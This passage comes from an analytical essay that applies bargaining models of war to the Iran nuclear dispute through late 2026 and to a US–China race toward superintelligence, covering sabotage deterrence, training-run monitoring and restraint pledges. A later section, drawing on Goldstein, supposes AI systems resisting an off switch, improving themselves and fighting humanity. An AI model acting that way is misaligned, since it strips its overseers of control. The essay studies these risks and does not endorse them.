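Iran had no similar protection. If the United States broke the agreement, Iran could only stop keeping its own side. The agreement was not a treaty, and in March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen. Iran agreed anyway, perhaps because it needed the money and expected other countries to keep trading with it.

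President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. European governments stayed in the deal, but most of their large companies left Iran to keep their access to American banks and customers.

The US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran does not fit the simplest version of the theory, because the United States had not suddenly become stronger since signing it. It had a new president, who disliked the deal because some of its limits would expire and because it left out Iran's missiles and regional allies. This is closer to the problem of a leader who cannot bind a successor. The expiry dates do fit the theory, as an example of a cap that may end too soon. American strength also mattered, because Iran could not easily punish the United States for withdrawing.

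After the United States left the deal, Iran responded mainly by enriching more uranium. It kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them one after another. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Telser's remedy of ending the deal was dangerous for Iran, because each step it took to punish the United States for leaving brought it closer to the capability that its rivals were prepared to attack.

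### Iran from the strikes of 2025 to December 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran had just told inspectors about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the attack began. Afterwards Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, so an attack meant to stop a shift in power made the shift harder to detect.

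The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026 and began a wider war. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. By 1 December, the American navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers through the strait, and Qatar was still trying to restart the talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

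The nuclear dispute also remained unresolved. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. The next day the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to keep its most highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. The agency did not know whether the new plant there had survived.

The United States and Iran want different kinds of promises. The United States has demanded written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied by asking what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and the war resumed. He said that fighting had restarted only 15 days after the June agreement. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched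 Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the uranium abroad.

Araghchi was asking about a real imbalance. Iran would need years to replace the uranium, while the United States could restore sanctions or resume bombing within days. Iran would give up something physical for a promise, as Ukraine did. The two sides could reduce the imbalance by trading in stages. For example, Iran could dilute some of the uranium each time the United States released frozen money. The last stage would still be difficult, because Iran would then have no stockpile left to bargain with.

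But the main obstacle may be something other than distrust. The June memorandum broke down over shipping, and by late August Trump reportedly preferred economic pressure to reviving it on the original terms. Each government may think it will get a better deal by waiting. Iran's leaders may also want to keep the option of building a bomb whatever the United States promises. Their internal records are closed, so outsiders cannot examine their reasoning as Quek did with Japan's.

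### Disarmament that did not end in an attack

These cases are famous largely because they went badly. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil and received almost the same assurances as Ukraine on the same day. Russia has not invaded either. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990 without any such assurance, and nobody attacked it.

Of the four countries that have given up nuclear weapons on their soil, one was invaded by a country that had promised to respect its borders. Four cases are too few to give a useful rate (the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 81 per cent), and the cases differ in ways that matter. For example, Belarus is a close ally of Russia, and South Africa had no powerful enemy nearby by the time it disarmed.

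Case studies are poor evidence of how often a coming advantage ruins a deal, but much better evidence of how it does so. Japanese leaders began to argue for attacking the United States only after the embargo, and a dataset that recorded one war in 1941 would omit that sequence. In their 1946 proposals, the Soviet and American governments both claimed to want disarmament, but they could not agree on who should disarm first.

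## How the theory has been applied to advanced AI

Nobody has yet gained a decisive advantage through artificial intelligence, so the evidence on this subject consists of argument and forecast. It deserves less weight than the records of 1941 or 1946, when governments faced an actual shift in power and left some account of their reasons. Several writers have asked what the bargaining models imply when a party is building an AI system instead of a navy. Most of them focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field. They usually treat the United States as the rising party and China as the declining one.

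### Treaties signed before superintelligence

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney finds it difficult to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance to respect China's sovereignty after building superintelligence first, because international pressure would no longer work. In a separate essay, he explains that countries that break treaties usually lose trade and military partners. A country with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses and break its earlier agreements. He thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone has a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage, perhaps by inventing new weapons, outgrowing the rest of the world or undermining its rivals' nuclear forces. China might happily accept American superintelligence if it could count on getting a share of the wealth and keeping its independence.

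Delaney's estimate concerns M1(t+1) in Powell's condition, M2(t) + δM1(t+1) > B. This term is the amount the leader could secure by force after its rise. The estimate is a personal judgement and applies only if one country gets there alone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Delaney and Peter Wildeford have questioned whether any country would pull that far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one.

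M1(t+1) also depends on how much the winner would lose in a war. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a country is almost certain to win, from an overwhelming one, with which it also loses almost nothing in winning. Suppose B = 10 and δ = 0.9 again, but the two countries start level, with p = 0.5, and a war would destroy half of the benefits. Each side's fighting value is then 2.5. If party 1 is certain to win next year but a war would still destroy half of the benefits, it can secure 5. Its best offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so a deal is possible. If party 1 can win next year without destroying anything, it can secure all 10. Its best offer today is then only this year's benefits, worth 1, which is less than party 2's fighting value, so party 2 attacks.

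Party 2 may not be sure that this will happen. Suppose that next year party 1 either gains an overwhelming advantage or stays level with party 2 permanently. The table shows how high the chance of an overwhelming advantage must be before party 2 attacks.

| Share of the benefits a war destroys | If party 1 makes its best possible offer | If party 1 will dictate the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 17% |
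| 0.5 | 78% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 63% |
| 0.8 | Never attacks | Never attacks |

Countries with nuclear weapons probably belong in the lower half of the table. If a war would destroy more than about 64 per cent of the benefits, an even chance that party 1 gains an overwhelming advantage would not make party 2 attack, even if party 1 would then dictate the terms.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers who have seen no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, so they will underestimate M1(t+1). It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But if the rival's best AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate, a government might take that risk, as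 the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Both reasons therefore weaken as superintelligence gets closer.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Party 2 can also try to stop the project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state could use cyberattacks to spoil a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or even bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter AI research that AI systems carry out with no people involved. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, respond in gradual steps and let each other verify what they are doing.

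This proposal aims to keep M1(t+1) from rising. Party 2 enforces a cap on party 1 by threatening to attack, much as Debs and Monteiro describe for visible military investment.

But sabotage that destroys little also raises M2(t), because it gives party 2 a better alternative to a deal than war. Suppose sabotage destroys only 5 per cent of the benefits and leaves the two sides level. Party 2 can then expect 4.75 from sabotage, compared with 2.5 from war. Even if party 1 makes its best offer, party 2 will act if it thinks the chance of an overwhelming advantage is above 44 per cent, down from 78 per cent. The threat of sabotage therefore makes a clash more likely unless it also persuades party 1 not to build.

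Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that it would. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country loses about as much by halting its programme as by suffering an attack, since it loses the programme either way. Iklé had the same worry about responses that merely restore the old balance. In the example, party 1 gets 5 if it holds back, 4.75 if it builds and sabotage stops it, and 9.5 if it builds and nothing stops it, so sabotage has to succeed about 95 per cent of the time to make holding back the better choice.

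Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A country that wants to protect its data centres must spend money and effort it could have used for research, and one that ignores early warnings reveals how determined it is. This is a reasonable argument that the threat could slow a rival down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence to slow progress but not to stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states would have only missiles left to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

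Other critics dispute M2(t) directly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres that are too big and hot to hide easily underground, poor security at most AI companies, and fragile chip supply chains. These weaknesses make some disruption look feasible, but a deterrent needs to do more than cause some disruption.

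Party 2 also has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) disputes the assumption that both sides know M1(t+1), arguing that governments cannot watch a rival's progress closely enough. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A government could miss a breakthrough like this, or mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

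David Abecassis adds that AI systems might need only days or weeks to improve themselves beyond a rival's reach. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that bad information would cause trouble in any race for superintelligence, with or without their proposal. The second reply is fair, but it does not show that sabotage would make mistakes less dangerous. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja also compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has since become less encouraging, because Iran had shut inspectors out of the bombed sites and a wider war began the following February.

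Delaney puts the chance that the standoff delays AI by at least six months at about 25 per cent. He gets this by multiplying three estimates: about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then attack American AI projects, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. But his second step already requires attacks that cause a six-month delay. By his definitions, the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the threat works without China having to attack.

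### When both sides could lose

Many of these writers also worry that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. Suppose this happens with probability c and leaves both countries with nothing from next year on. If party 1 builds and nobody interferes, its expected payoff is 0.5 + 9(1 − c). If both countries hold back, each gets 5. Party 1 therefore prefers a joint halt if c is above one half, even if party 2 makes no threat.

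*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a moratorium need not be against a state's interest. Whether it is depends on each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is. The paper finds only limited room for a moratorium at present, with some signs of change. In terms of Powell's condition, the risk of losing control reduces what a leader can expect from its rise, which lowers M1(t+1).

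The halt has to be mutual. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why with a comparison to nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth more than 910 when π is 0.1, but only about 12 when π is 0.9. A country that can reliably retaliate is therefore fairly safe. In an AI race, the country that comes second gets almost nothing if the leader controls its AI, and suffers the same disaster as the leader if the leader loses control. Waiting alone does not make the second country safer, so the fear of disaster gives it no reason to wait unless the leader waits too.

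This conclusion assumes that the follower's nuclear weapons will no longer protect it. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, because a country can keep its launch systems offline and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. If so, the leader would be in a strong position but could not win without heavy losses, and M1(t+1) would be much lower.

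### Promising not to use the advantage

The United States could continue its project and try to convince others that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it might do so. The paper's proposals would lower M1(t+1) by limiting what the United States could take, or would want to take, after its rise.

They see two main difficulties. A country's behaviour while others can resist it is weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders come to power and existing leaders may want more once they can get it. Even a sincere promise from today's government can therefore be unreliable.

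Patell and Guest argue that a government could not show good intentions here by doing something expensive upfront, as governments often try to do. Suppose a restrained leader would be content with half of the benefits, worth 5, while an aggressive leader would take half this year and everything afterwards, worth 9.5. Both would get 2.5 from a war. To avoid a preventive attack, the restrained leader would give up as much as 2.5 and the aggressive one as much as 7, so China could not tell them apart by what they were willing to give up. A public promise may not work either, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.

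A penalty that the United States would suffer only if it broke its promise looks more useful. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and the United States forfeits them if it attacks. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

With the same numbers, taking everything from next year on is worth 10 and continuing to share is worth 5. The escrow must therefore be worth at least 5, or five years of the benefits the two countries share. AI might also make the American economy grow so much that a deposit that is enormous by today's standards would no longer matter. And like any hostage, the deposit restrains its owner less if the owner can take it back by force.

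The United States could also try to make its own aggression impossible. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that would refuse to help attack other countries, and weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that describes how its AI should behave. As with programs that read each other, this works only if the owner can't replace or alter the program. At present, anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

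China would also have to check that no secret system existed. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. An AI could also refuse to build such successors, but locking in a rule over many generations would make it harder to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if China is unsure what will happen, because the United States then does not have to remove all doubt. Suppose a war would destroy half the benefits and party 1 will dictate the terms, so party 2 attacks if it puts the chance of losing everything above 33 per cent. If party 2 sees a 50 per cent chance that party 1 will gain an overwhelming advantage and an 80 per cent chance that party 1 would exploit it, the overall chance is 40 per cent, and party 2 attacks. If several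 modest measures lower the chance of exploitation to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to 30 per cent and party 2 holds back. This assumes that party 2 would be no worse off than before if party 1 gained the advantage but did not exploit it. The argument is convincing, but it works best early on, while China still doubts that such an advantage is possible.

### Monitoring large training runs

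Any limit on AI also needs a way to catch cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips. They could still do the training, but only under monitoring. This is a weaker demand than a cap, and is meant to give each side warning of what the other is doing.

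Large training runs are fairly good targets for monitoring because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and they leave evidence before the model is finished. Under Daley's proposal, AI companies and data centre operators would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint body would compare these with inventories of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Some chips might eventually use cryptography to let their owners prove how they had used them without revealing the details of the training.

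The transparency trade-off is severe for AI because the same data centre may serve companies, researchers and spies. Daley's main addition is that AI makes the trade-off worse over time. Better analysis lets inspectors learn more from the same records, including those collected years earlier, so the side under inspection wants to hand over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, so a technically better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

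How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Progress in AI can also make the agreed limit obsolete. With better algorithms, a developer might train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, or finish a secret run sooner. A shorter run, like a shorter breakout time, gives monitors fewer chances to catch it. Daley warns that if monitors discover the run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants continuous monitoring during training and penalties that the parties agree on in advance.

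He proposes that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they settle their negotiating positions. The tests would measure what each method reveals beyond whether a country is complying, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had kept. Scientists did similar joint work on nuclear tests for two decades, a pace that is far too slow for AI.

Daley assumes that some workable deal exists, so he does not dispute Powell's condition. Monitoring reduces M1(t+1) only if it leads someone to stop the project. Daley also acknowledges that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has no reason to join, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. His proposal suits two countries that are nearly level in the race and unsure who will win, and it may lose its appeal to the leader as soon as the gap starts to widen.

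### When the rising party is an AI system

The same models can describe conflict between people and the AI systems themselves. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems that can do most human jobs, have goals that conflict with ours and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out systems far stronger than people because bargaining models are not useful when the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares such a fight to a person stepping on an anthill.

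His first reason to expect bargains to fail is that neither side could judge the other's strength. An AI's test score does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People may also assume that machines will always obey them. Overconfidence can push the two sides' combined demands above the total available, as with the two fishing countries.

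The second reason is a shift in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, but they sometimes gain particular abilities suddenly. They may also help design better versions of themselves. People would then be the declining party and could expect any bargain to get worse for them. Goldstein is especially worried about sudden gains, because Fearon found that gradual ones often allow a peaceful series of concessions. The concern is plausible, though a sudden improvement on a test need not make an AI system suddenly more likely to win a war.

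Some of the likely disputes would be about power itself. An AI that wants to pursue its goals has reason to resist an off switch, and people have reason to insist on one. Accepting the switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while a right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI. Chadefaux's work suggests that a limited shift can be acceptable if the limit holds and the other side gets something in return.

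Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would go. He borrows Schelling's idea of focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a river, a border or the line between soldiers and civilians. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Enemies usually become that confident by exchanging similar restraints, such as sparing each other's cities. But AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

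Goldstein proposes several remedies for these problems. He wants better ways to measure what AI systems can do and to understand how they work, and he wants people to design systems that weigh evidence as humans do. To limit the shift in power, he would slow the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, people could separate military AI from civilian AI, or give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight each other.

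The proposals vary widely in how practical they are. Measuring AI capabilities is useful even if the other proposals are rejected. Capping the growth of those capabilities is easier in one respect than capping a rival's navy, because people build the AI systems and don't need their consent. But humanity is not a single party, and a government or company that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. The cap therefore depends on solving the problem between states first. An AI state in Antarctica would have a clear border, but it would also give AI systems a base where they could grow stronger.

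### Legal rights for AI systems

Goldstein also wants to make peace more valuable through trade, an idea he and Peter Salib develop in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and AI systems could find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable the other first. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make small trades repeatedly. An AI that attacked people would lose its future income, and people who destroyed a useful AI would lose its work.

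This would make a deal easier in the same way as the fishing countries' canning trade. Rights would also give AI systems something to lose now, while people are still stronger. Without rights, an AI that expects its owner to shut it down or replace it may see little reason to cooperate.

The main objection is that these rights last only while people can enforce them. Human courts and police can protect people's and AI systems' property from each other as long as both have to obey. If AI systems became strong enough to ignore a court, they would keep their contracts only when trade was worth more to them than what they could take. In the fishing example, party 1 left a treaty worth 3 a season once its navy could secure 4.

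AI systems may also need to trade with humans less over time. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, but those gains may be small compared with the land and energy that the stronger side could seize. The systems Goldstein describes can already do most human work, so from the start they could do for themselves most of what they would otherwise trade for. Property rights could even speed up the shift in power, because AI systems could spend what they earned on more computing power. Fearon studied this problem, in which each concession also strengthens the side that receives it.

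AI systems might still want to keep the courts if they needed protection from one another, but they could set up a legal system that protected their own property and not ours. Goldstein considers only AI of roughly human strength, so his analysis gives no reason to expect rights to protect people from much stronger systems. Rights could help keep the peace while each side can still hurt the other. Rights would protect people for longer if something also limited how fast AI systems gained power.

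### The pledges of 2026

So far, AI companies and governments have mostly made promises about safety measures and talks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

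Anthropic wrote the old pledge as its own policy and could rewrite it. Its rivals had promised nothing in return, so the change did not break a deal with them. The change fits the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating alone brings the worst result. Under the new terms, Anthropic is most likely to pause when it is far enough ahead to do so without losing its lead, which is also when a rising party has the most to gain by continuing.

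In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among companies, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

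Outside evaluators could help each company find out whether its rivals are being careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in, but they haven't promised to slow down by any particular amount. Neither company's promise comes with a penalty for breaking it, so a company that feared falling behind could withdraw.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and Trump's appointment of Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" does not change that.

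The United States and China have also agreed to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, the Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These terms do not limit what either country may build, and nothing obliges either to keep talking.

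An incident channel could still prevent an attack that starts from a misunderstanding, such as mistaking an accident for sabotage. Talking without binding promises also halved the war rate among the students in Nanjing. But those students mostly used the talks to agree on an equal split, while the United States and China have not yet said what a fair division of the benefits of superintelligence would be.
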